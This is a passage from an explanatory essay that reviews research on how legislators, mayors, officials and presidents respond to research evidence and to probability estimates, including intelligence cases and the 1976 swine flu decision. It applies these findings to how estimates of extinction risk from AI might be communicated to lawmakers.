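Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing. In absolute terms, Zelizer puts the effect at one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators he talked to. Most briefings were favourable, but one described a drafting flaw in the bill. Legislators who received that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill and to vote for it. This result matters more than the 60% increase because it involves actual votes and shows that legislators responded to the content of the research, rather than only rewarding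 a friendly intern for his time.

The briefings also influenced the office mates of the legislators who received them. Legislators in this state shared offices, where their assistants sat in the same room and talked all day. Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and, combining the two years, found that the effect on office mates was about 60% as large as the effect on the briefed legislators themselves.

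Christian Fong, interviewed in the same programme, found a similar pattern in Congress. When a member joined a committee in the middle of a session, colleagues who regularly cosponsored that member's bills began to vote with the member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed on 73% of votes, so four more is a sizeable share of the votes on which they had disagreed. Expert testimony may therefore have much of its effect indirectly, through a legislator whom others already trust on the subject.

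Bills for veterans are an easy case, since few legislators want to oppose them. Zelizer expects colleagues to influence each other much less on prominent and contested bills, where legislators already know more. Even popular bills can fail on cost. One of the 16 bills would have let students in military training keep a state scholarship through the extra classes required of them, but it would have cost about half a million dollars that the state did not have to spare, and it did not pass. A law that slows down a major industry would face a much harder fight over money.

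Zelizer's briefings also divided legislators, convincing those inclined to support a bill but not those inclined to oppose it. By contrast, Nathan Lee's survey experiment, *Do policy makers listen to experts?* (2022), found that policy makers of both parties moved towards the evidence, even when it went against their own side. Lee showed local and state policy makers established expert findings on three policy debates, some awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats.

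The two results are compatible, because Lee's respondents were answering a survey and Zelizer's legislators were taking a public position. A politician can accept that a finding is true and still see no advantage in signing the bill. But changing politicians' beliefs may also be difficult. Christensen and Moynihan (2024) found that biased readings of policy information were harder to correct among politicians than among the general public.

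### Mayors who could act alone

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study conducted with a national association of municipalities in Brazil. Brazilian mayors have considerable power over local policy and can often put an idea into practice without persuading a legislature.

The experiment involved 1,818 mayors attending a convention in the capital. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, picked at random, to an optional 45-minute session on research into a simple policy of sending taxpayers letters that remind them to pay. A presenter went through several randomised trials in which such letters had increased tax payments, and the mayors took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in the mayors' municipalities whether they were sending the letters.

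Nearly two years after the session, about 32% of municipalities in the control group were using the letters. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points, or about a third. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by roughly 4 points, which is still a lot for a single talk. The mayors' tax officials had also changed their beliefs about the letters.

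Hjort and colleagues think the research findings drove the change, but they acknowledge other explanations. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, although a third of the control group already used them. The session may have made tax collection seem more urgent, although it didn't increase the use of another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying. A recommendation from the same people might also have worked equally well without any evidence, in which case the mayors were responding to expert testimony rather than the numbers.

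In both experiments, the evidence was about something the official could do the next day, such as signing a bill or sending some letters. A p(doom) doesn't come with such an action, so a legislator who believes it still has to find a bill that would lower the risk and a majority to pass it. Advocates who meet legislators about AI often bring a specific bill as well as a warning, and these experiments suggest that the bill matters more. Neither Zelizer nor Hjort and colleagues tested a warning alone, so the experiments don't show that the warning is useless.

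These experiments also didn't vary the size of any number. The mayors might have adopted reminder letters just as often if the reported effect had been half as large.

### Ten times the impact for twice the money

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, directly tested officials' sensitivity to magnitude. Their participants were 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies, mostly in senior grades, whose work involves producing, interpreting or acting on evidence about government programmes. Each participant read descriptions of six imaginary programmes and chose the highest cost at which each programme would be worth funding, from a list running from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

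The descriptions gave three facts that determine a programme's impact: how many people it reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the measured result was the final goal or only a step towards it. Multiplying these gives the number of person-years of benefit. For example, suppose a programme reaches a million people and gets an extra 10% of them to click on an advertisement for a health group. If one in 100 of those people joins because of the programme, and the effect lasts a year, the impact is 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1,000 person-years. Toma and Bell randomly varied the three facts so that some officials saw a version with 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the weakest one.

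The study measured sensitivity as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which an official's valuation rises when impact rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, an official values a programme with ten times the impact ten times as much, and at 0, impact makes no difference. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they would pay about twice as much (10 to the power 0.33) for ten times the impact, and about ten times as much for a thousand times the impact. Officials varied widely, though. The most sensitive quarter valued programmes almost in proportion to impact, while the least sensitive quarter gave nearly the same value to a programme and to one with a thousand times its impact.

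A low elasticity may not be a mistake, because an official might get most of the career benefit from launching a programme at all, however many people it reaches. To test whether officials also found the programmes hard to value, Toma and Bell tried two aids that gave no extra information about the programme. One was a calculator that converted total cost into annual cost per person helped, and the other showed two versions of the same programme side by side. If the officials had simply not cared about impact, neither aid should have changed their answers much, but both did. Toma and Bell also ran the experiment on 500 members of the public, who tried the aids together as well as separately.

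| How the programmes appeared | What officials would pay for 10 times the impact | What the public would pay for 10 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no aid | 2.1 times as much | 1.6 times as much |
| With the calculator | 3.4 times | 2.4 times |
| Side by side | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |
| Side by side, with the calculator | Not tested | 4.0 times |

The aids worked mainly by lowering what people would pay for the weakest programmes. Officials who had used an aid were no more sensitive to impact on later questions without one. The side-by-side view had a narrower effect than the table suggests. It helped officials see that one programme was better than the other, but they still distinguished poorly between programmes with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the best one's impact.

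Toma and Bell varied how much good a programme would do, not the probability of a disaster, so any application to AI risk is a guess. In the earlier example, a safeguard against a $100 billion disaster is worth $100 million if the risk is 1% and $1 billion if it is 10%. An official who values it correctly at 1% but has an elasticity of 0.33 would pay only about $215 million at 10%. If the safeguard costs $500 million, she would turn it down at both levels of risk, even though at 10% it is worth twice its cost.

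The side-by-side result suggests that it could help to present the AI estimate next to the estimated probability of another disaster that the government already pays to prevent. But this could backfire for advocates with low estimates, because comparison mostly made the smaller programme look worse.

The newest study of officials, *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), appears at first to contradict Toma and Bell. It surveyed 1,713 employees of American cities and counties in November 2025. Each saw tables comparing two imaginary programmes on 15 features, such as cost, political support and the size of the effect, and said which programme, if either, they would recommend. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. No other feature had a third as much influence. Favourable rather than unfavourable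 political conditions raised the likelihood of a recommendation by 8.9 points, and low rather than high cost raised it by 5.7.

The two studies are more consistent than this suggests. Spohn and colleagues always showed two programmes side by side, an arrangement that made Toma and Bell's officials more sensitive. Their 28 points also come from comparing a large effect with none. An official can easily see that a working programme is better than one that doesn't work, yet have little idea how much more to pay for a programme that works ten times as well as another. Similarly, a legislator might react strongly to the difference between "no risk" and "10%" but hardly at all to the difference between 10% and 30%.

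Officials' recommendations also depended on how an effect was expressed. In the housing version of the survey, an imaginary city had an eviction rate of 6%, and a large effect could be expressed as a fall of half a standard deviation, 1.5 percentage points or 25%. These were equivalent, given the figures that officials saw. Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they read a percentage change than when they read either of the other forms. An advocate can exploit this by saying that a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter rather than from 2% to 1.5%.

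Few of these respondents resemble a legislator deciding on an AI law. Only 2.5% held elected office, and fewer than 1% of the people contacted took part. Toma and Bell's officials also made quick judgements about imaginary programmes. Real funding decisions can take months and involve many people, which might make them more or less sensitive to impact.

### Weak and strong evidence

Officials should also care how good a number is, but in these experiments the quality of the evidence made little difference. Spohn and colleagues told some officials that a programme's results came from a randomised experiment and others that they came from a focus group, which is a poor way to measure an effect. The randomised experiment made a recommendation only 2.2 points more likely, a difference that could be due to chance. Raising the number of people studied from 20 to 5,000 added 3.2 points. Officials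 also tended to assume that programmes with large effects had better evidence behind them, when only the size of the effect differed. If they read risk estimates in the same way, a high p(doom) might seem better founded than a low one just because it is high.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared how much people changed their beliefs after seeing new evidence with how much they should have. Their 400 respondents came mostly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policy makers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each respondent assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as school meals, on school enrolment. They then saw results that were better or worse than they had predicted, and gave their probabilities again. Some results came with a narrow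 confidence interval, some with a wide one and some with none.

The standard for comparison is Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If *m* is a person's original best guess and *y* is the study's result, the new best guess should be

*m* + *k*(*y* − *m*), where *k* = *V* / (*V* + *S*).

Here *V* is the variance of the person's original belief and *S* is the variance of the study's result. *V* is large if the person was unsure, and *S* is large if the study was imprecise. Suppose an official expects school meals to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 4 points. If the study is precise, with a variance of 0.25, then *k* is 0.8 and the official's new guess should be 3.6. If it is imprecise, with a variance of 4, then *k* is 0.2 and the new guess should be 2.4.

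Respondents distinguished less than they should have between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their beliefs more after good news than after equally surprising bad news. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than they would have if they had followed Bayes' rule from the same starting point. The biases could also make them overconfident, with a range of plausible effects 31% too narrow. Policy makers were no more biased than researchers, but they knew less about the programmes and were more confident in their initial beliefs.

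Hjort and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors. The officials learned the result of a study on early childhood programmes and revised their beliefs towards it, more so when the study was large. But by the researchers' rough calculations, they still gave too little weight to its size, and about a quarter did not revise their beliefs at all.

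If the preference for good news extends from the benefits of programmes to the risks of disasters, a legislator who hears both the specialists' and the superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI would give the lower one more weight than the evidence justifies. Nobody has tested this. National security officials, who regularly read estimates of one-off events, might handle such figures differently from people who run school meal programmes.

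Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Reporting sample sizes could mislead legislators about extinction risk, though, because the only sample size for those estimates is the number of experts who answered. If that number is large, a legislator might trust the experts' median far more than their skill at forecasting justifies.

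## Intelligence estimates in words and in numbers

Intelligence analysts regularly estimate the chances of one-off events, such as whether an invasion will succeed or whether a fugitive is in a particular house. Past cases can't settle such questions, so the estimates are personal judgements, like p(doom). American analysts usually express these probabilities in words rather than numbers, and critics have long blamed those words for bad decisions. The history is more complicated than that, but it has led researchers to test how officials respond to words and to numbers.

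### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, evaluated a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues report in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the Chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President John F. Kennedy only that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote the report, later said he had expected people to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

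The rest of the document made that reading easy. The full text, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, gives a "favorable assessment" of the chances of initial military success, but makes ultimate success depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. It gives no probability for either. A reader had to supply that probability and combine it with the favourable one, which a figure of 30% would have made unnecessary.

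Kennedy approved a revised plan in March. The exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces had defeated them by the 19th. Gray believed that his vague wording had enabled the blunder, and Kennedy resented his advisers for not expressing their doubts more clearly.

It is less certain that "30%" would have stopped Kennedy. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* explains that "fair chance" described an earlier plan, for a landing near the port of Trinidad, which Kennedy rejected because it involved the United States too openly. The chiefs thought the replacement at the Bay of Pigs was feasible but less promising, so 30% would have been too high for the operation he approved. Kennedy also had doubts until 13 April, when Jack Hawkins, the Marine colonel advising the exiles, telegraphed that he had become more confident they could overthrow Castro. This expert testimony contained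 no number, and it largely reassured the president.

A 30% chance can also be worth taking. If success would bring a gain *B* and failure a loss *C*, a leader who weighs outcomes by their probability should go ahead when the probability of success is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*).

If failure would do as much harm as success would do good, the cut-off for going ahead is a 50% chance of success. If it would do only a third as much harm, the cut-off is 25%, and a 30% chance is good enough. An official inquiry found that Kennedy and his senior officials had the strong impression that the exiles could turn to guerrilla warfare if they lost the beachhead, which made failure seem less serious. Richard Bissell, who ran the planning at the CIA, had told Kennedy in late March that the men would have to withdraw instead. Kennedy also did not want to face the embarrassment of cancelling the operation and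 disbanding the brigade. A clear estimate of 30% might therefore have changed the decision only if someone had been equally clear about how much harm failure would do.

### One eyewitness in Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that a reader could take this to mean either that the chance was 90% or that most analysts agreed it was 60%. Congress authorised the use of force later that month.

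Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons depended on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had told German intelligence that Iraq was producing biological agents in laboratories mounted on trucks. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented this account to the United Nations Security Council, with drawings of the vehicles. He described an eyewitness who had been present during production and at an accident that killed 12 technicians. The Germans had not let American officers question Curveball. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the judgement about mobile laboratories was based largely on his word, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made up the story.

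His account was as distinctive as the stories people remembered best in the memory experiments. But the secretary of state presented it to the Security Council with the backing of the intelligence agencies, so nobody can separate the effect of the story from the effect of the people vouching for it. Powell's speech came four months after the vote in Congress and cannot have influenced it, though the intelligence that legislators had before the vote already included the engineer's claims.

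Nobody gave President George W. Bush or Congress a probability that the engineer was telling the truth. If the agencies had written "60%, mainly on the word of a man we have not met", the war would have been harder to justify in public. It might not have stopped Bush, who had other reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein gone. And analysts who believed the engineer might well have written "90%", which would have strengthened the case for war.

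The lack of a number was probably not the main problem. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were. John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, blames not allowing enough challenge to the prevailing narrative. State Department analysts did challenge the claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and they were right that the tubes had another use, which was for rockets. The October estimate included their dissent, but it changed nothing.

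### From 30% to 95% on bin Laden

In March 2011 President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, summarise published accounts of the meeting. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%, most people said about 80%, and some said only 30 or 40%. Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and, in this account, concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. He ordered a raid on the compound, and bin Laden was there.

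Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president had a logical way to handle the spread. Imagine two urns that look the same. In one, 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other 80% are. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one, because

½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%.

If two equally credible advisers say 40% and 80%, the president should act as he would on a single estimate of 60%. To reach 50%, he would have to give the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one. The five figures reported from the meeting (95, 80, 60, 40 and 30%) average 61%, and counting most of the advisers at 80% would raise that average. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that by calling the odds a coin flip, Obama had implicitly given most weight to the least credible estimates.

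Kay disputes that Obama concluded this, and stresses that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Averaging the estimates is also difficult in practice because the advisers were judging the same circumstantial evidence, so their estimates were not independent. When Obama asked why the CIA's own figures differed so much, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a run of successes, while his work on Iraq had left him wary of circumstantial cases. Obama learned more from that explanation than from either number, though he might not have asked for it if both men had said "likely".

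Another number would probably have made no difference unless it was much lower. Obama went ahead at what he seems to have regarded as even odds, so he would presumably have done the same at 60 or 80%. His cut-off was somewhere below 50%, but nobody knows where. The difference between autumn 2010, when he asked for more intelligence, and the following spring, when he acted, was that the CIA had run out of ways to identify the occupants. Every week of waiting also gave them another chance to leave.

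### Testing words against numbers

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran the first direct test of whether numbers change national security judgements. They recruited 407 officials at two advanced military colleges. Most were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. About 3,000 members of the public took the same surveys online.

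In the first experiment, 208 of the officials read about three imaginary proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. In the hostage scenario, the Islamic State group was holding three American aid workers, perhaps at a compound in Syria. Half the officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The others read "65 percent" and "80 percent". The two versions were otherwise identical, and both said that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The officials then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, from 1 to 7. The researchers also varied how promising each proposal looked. For example, the chance that the hostages were at the compound was even in the pessimistic version and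 80% in the optimistic one.

The other 199 officials read only the middle version of the hostage scenario.

| Who answered | Scenario | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words (7-point scale) | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three scenarios, all versions | −0.10 | Yes |
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.92 | Unlikely |
| 199 officials at the second college | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.81 | Very unlikely |
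| 1,458 members of the public | All three scenarios, all versions | −0.45 | Very unlikely |

Numbers made people more cautious, but almost all the evidence from officials comes from one version of one scenario. However, two separate groups of officials responded to that version in nearly the same way. Seeing numbers also raised the 199 officials' average support for delay from 3.14 to 4.11.

People given numbers may have been more cautious because they could multiply them. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are multiply to a 52% chance of success, and the scenario warned that the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages if the raid failed. "Likely" and "very likely" suggest much better odds. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone did this calculation. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open whether the extra caution came from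 thinking harder about the risk or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

Respondents were also sensitive to the size of the probabilities, which matters more for the question of whether numbers sway decisions. They generally opposed the pessimistic versions and supported the optimistic ones, whether the probabilities were given in words or numbers. But the probabilities ranged from roughly 50 to 80%, where a 15-point change plainly matters when deciding on a raid. These officials were not asked to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% one.

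It is also unclear whether this caution would lead to more or less action on AI. In these scenarios, acting was the risky choice. A legislator might see either passing a new law or not passing one as the risky choice, and an official who becomes "readier to gather information" may just commission a study.

### Asking officials to produce the numbers

In the second experiment, the 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public made estimates instead of reading them, judging how likely each of 35 statements was to be true. Most of the statements concerned facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Half the participants answered in percentages, and half chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

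Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. If someone gives a statement a 60% chance and it is true, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it is false, the score is 0.6² = 0.36.

The officials who used numbers scored 14% worse on accuracy than those who used words. They also expressed more certainty, with estimates that were on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the phrases. This extra certainty accounted for the whole difference in accuracy. The difference came mainly from the weakest respondents, and in the better half of each sample the two groups did about equally well.

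The size of the gap depends on how one interprets the phrases. On a scale of seven equal steps, "remote" covers 0 to 14%, but many people reserve it for much smaller chances. When the researchers instead used the meaning people usually give each phrase, the officials' gap shrank to 6%.

### What a word loses

Readers disagree widely about what probability words mean, and so do governments. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, compared the official American and British intelligence scales and found that they differed on every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20 to 45% on the American scale and 15 to 20% on the British one. Publishing a scale doesn't solve the problem. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as over 90%, but when people in Britain and Australia read sentences from its reports with the definitions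 at hand, only about a quarter of their interpretations fell in the official ranges. That share rose to 41 to 50% when the researchers used ranges based on how ordinary readers understand the phrases.

The published risk reports of AI companies also contain verbal ratings, and the intelligence scales suggest that words would convey an estimate of extinction risk badly. On the American scale of 2015, a 10% chance is "very unlikely". On the British scale, it falls into a gap between "remote" (below 10%) and "unlikely" (which starts at 15%). An official who read that human extinction within a decade was "very unlikely" might well feel reassured, even though the same estimate caused such alarm when it was given as a number.

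Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much information forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 380 questions were about topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category and measured how much its Brier score worsened. With three categories, for example, every forecast between 67 and 100% became 83.3%.

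| What replaced the percentages | Categories | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American intelligence phrases, 2015 scale | 7, narrower at the ends | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal steps | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| Verbs such as "we judge" | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

The losses for superforecasters are huge partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. If one of them gives an event a 98% chance and it happens, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83.3% makes the score about 0.028, some 70 times worse, though both forecasts were good. For forecasters as a whole, a well-designed scale of seven phrases made scores less than 1% worse. Using two or three vague categories, or a phrase such as "fair chance" that isn't on any scale, does more harm to accuracy.

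Extra precision did not always help. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities below 14%, rounding them all to the middle of that range slightly improved the typical score. Rounding consistently lost useful information only when the small probabilities came from superforecasters. Most estimates of extinction from AI are in this range. The specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% from the 2022 tournament would both be labelled "remote", although by the earlier formula a safeguard is worth nearly eight times as much at the higher figure. That difference would matter a great deal if the figures were reliable, but most people's precise figures are least reliable when the probabilities are small.

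### Probability and confidence

A probability indicates how likely something is, while analytic confidence is how good a basis the analyst has for that probability. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She might also give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election only because she knows nothing about the candidates, in which case her confidence in the estimate would be low.

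Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" combines three things a decision maker needs to know separately: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with further investigation. The evidence before the bin Laden raid was circumstantial and the disagreement was wide, but little more investigation was possible, which was a reason to act.

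President Bush faced nearly the opposite situation in 2007, when the CIA found that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, told him that it was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence because nobody had found the other parts. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike. The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so waiting carried little risk. The probability was higher than in the bin Laden case, but it was not enough to make Bush act.

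Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 students at the National War College three more imaginary decisions to see whether officials use these distinctions. Analysts put the chance that hostages were in a compound, for instance, at either 60% or 75%. The researchers also varied whether the analysts had a little reliable evidence or a lot, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their assessment.

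The officials supported action more when the probability was 15 percentage points higher, which is direct evidence that the size of an estimate affects their decisions. They also supported it more when the analysts agreed and when further investigation was unlikely to help. Reliable evidence had a similar effect, but it fell just short of statistical significance. When investigation could change the estimate, support for delay was 5.2 to 5.3 out of 7 whether or not the analysts agreed. When it could not, support for delay was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they mostly agreed.

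Estimates of extinction risk from AI rarely come with this kind of information. A legislator who hears "10%" can guess that the evidence is thin and that people disagree widely. It is harder for her to find out whether two more years of research would change the figure, and she most needs to know that if she is choosing between passing a law now and passing one later.

### How overconfident officials are

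For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials in surveys at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. A typical question was how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50%" to everything. Statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores. If they had been less certain in every judgement, 96% of them would have scored better.

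The officials also tended to believe whatever a question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 pairs of questions like this they added up to 110%. An official who hears only the question "how likely is AI to cause a catastrophe?" may lean the same way, and so may the expert who answers it.

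Overconfidence was easy to reduce. Before the survey, Friedman randomly chose some officials to spend an average of two minutes reading a short explanation. It told them that earlier participants had been badly overconfident, showed them a graph, and said that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better). Nearly all the improvement came from greater caution. They still did worse than they would have by always answering "50%", and nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

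These were quick survey answers, and considered intelligence reports can be much better. A study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found them underconfident, if anything. Still, the survey results make Obama's coin flip look more reasonable. When Friedman's officials said 80%, they were right 55% of the time, so a president who heard "80%" from most of the room and acted as if it were 50% was making roughly the correction the data later supported.

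When officials gave a statement a 10% chance of being true, it was true 32% of the time, and Friedman advises treating such estimates as closer to 40%. But his questions were about matters such as which of two groups had killed more people, where one of the two answers had to be right. His results are therefore no reason to raise a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction to 30 or 40%.

### The objection that numbers give false precision

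Many intelligence professionals think it is dishonest to put a number on a judgement like this. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the American agencies' joint estimates, said that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Analysts also have a self-interested motive for avoiding numbers, because a vague phrase is harder to prove wrong.

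To answer Lowenthal's question, the difference between 60 and 70% reflected more than conviction, at least for the Good Judgment Project's subjects. Rounding away such differences made their forecasts less accurate. Neither numeracy nor education predicted who could make fine distinctions, but an hour's training and practice did.

The council worries that readers might mistake a number for science and act rashly. In the 2017 experiment, readers given numbers were instead more cautious and more interested in further information. That is reassuring, but both versions of each scenario warned that the analysts' judgements were subjective. News stories about p(doom) often omit such warnings, and nobody has repeated the experiment without the warning.

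The objection is strongest for the people who produce the numbers, who became more extreme when they had to give percentages. But using words instead doesn't solve the problem, since statements that officials called "almost certain" in Friedman's 2025 study were false 32% of the time. Obama's complaint that the percentages disguised uncertainty is also fair, but "likely" would have disguised it at least as well. A better remedy is to give one number and explain how reliable it is and what might change it.

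All these tests depend on finding out who was right. The factual questions could be checked the same day, and the Good Judgment Project's forecasters made their predictions 76 days on average before a question closed. Researchers could therefore check calibration and work out how precise an estimate could usefully be. They can't do that with estimates of extinction by 2100, because nobody can score those in time to use them. An official who wants numbers about AI that she can check would do better to ask about the next year or two, for example whether a model will, by a given date, break into a defended network without help. The answers would show her whose numbers to trust on similar questions, though the 2022 tournament suggests they would not show her whose p(doom) to trust.

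## Two epidemic decisions: swine flu in 1976 and Covid-19 in March 2020

Doctors can be as reluctant as intelligence analysts to put a number on a judgement. In 1976 American health officials urged President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country against a new flu, but would not tell him how likely an epidemic was. British ministers had far more numbers in March 2020, when they shut down much of ordinary life to slow Covid-19, but most were projections of what would happen under each policy rather than probabilities.

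### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976, flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February, the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified the virus in his case and three others as swine flu. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults.

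*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next administration's health secretary, reconstructs what followed from files and interviews. By early March laboratories had confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Investigators looked in the surrounding towns, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other place where it was spreading between people.

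On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at CDC to recommend vaccines for the following winter. Most of those present seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20%, though Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent flu specialist, thought one very likely. None of them mentioned a figure at the meeting. Few expected the virus to be severe, and nobody expected a literal repeat of 1918, because antibiotics would hold down the death rate. They agreed that a pandemic was possible, that manufacturers should make a vaccine, and that officials should plan how to give it to people.

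Officials described the danger in stronger terms as word of it moved up the government. David Sencer, the CDC director, wrote a memo for the president that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and gave the American death toll from the 1918 flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked what the probability was, and an official told him it was unknown. Later that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

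Mathews had apparently doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled. His figure assumed that the virus would spread and be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that this combination was very unlikely. If an expert gave each part a 2% chance, the chance of both was 2% × 2% = 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

Stories about the 1918 flu help explain why such a small chance came to be treated as a certainty. When Mathews's staff heard about the virus at their morning meeting, they began telling family stories about the 1918 pandemic. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had grown up with his father's accounts of it and remembered one about troops burying the dead in Pennsylvania. Mathews sent colleagues copies of a new history of the pandemic and gave one to Ford.

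The stories were one of several influences on the decision. Several of the experts wanted to show the country what preventive medicine could do, and White House aides worried about how Ford would look if he turned Sencer down and the memo leaked. Neustadt and Fineberg attribute the decision to seven or eight personal agendas that converged "in the remembered light of 1918".

On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. Every hand went up when he asked for a show of hands, and nobody spoke when he asked for objections. He then offered to hear doubts in private, waited a few minutes in the Oval Office, and went to announce the programme with Salk and Sabin beside him. One of the scientists later regretted not telling him to hold off vaccinating until the threat was real. Within about three weeks Congress had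 approved the $135 million Ford asked for.

### Why nobody gave Ford a probability

The experts regarded their percentages as personal judgements rather than science. Many doctors of that generation thought it unprofessional to state such judgements, especially to laymen, who might misunderstand them. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give them. Cooper did once offer "one to 99", which could mean a 1% chance or that he had no idea. A few weeks later, some of the same experts anonymously gave their figures to an academic study.

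A numerical estimate of the risk might not have changed Mathews's mind. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, which was enough to justify action if there was time. After a pandemic, he said, no politician could tell voters that he had done nothing because the chance was only two or five percent. By his account, the size of the risk made no difference to him, although he was speaking in hindsight.

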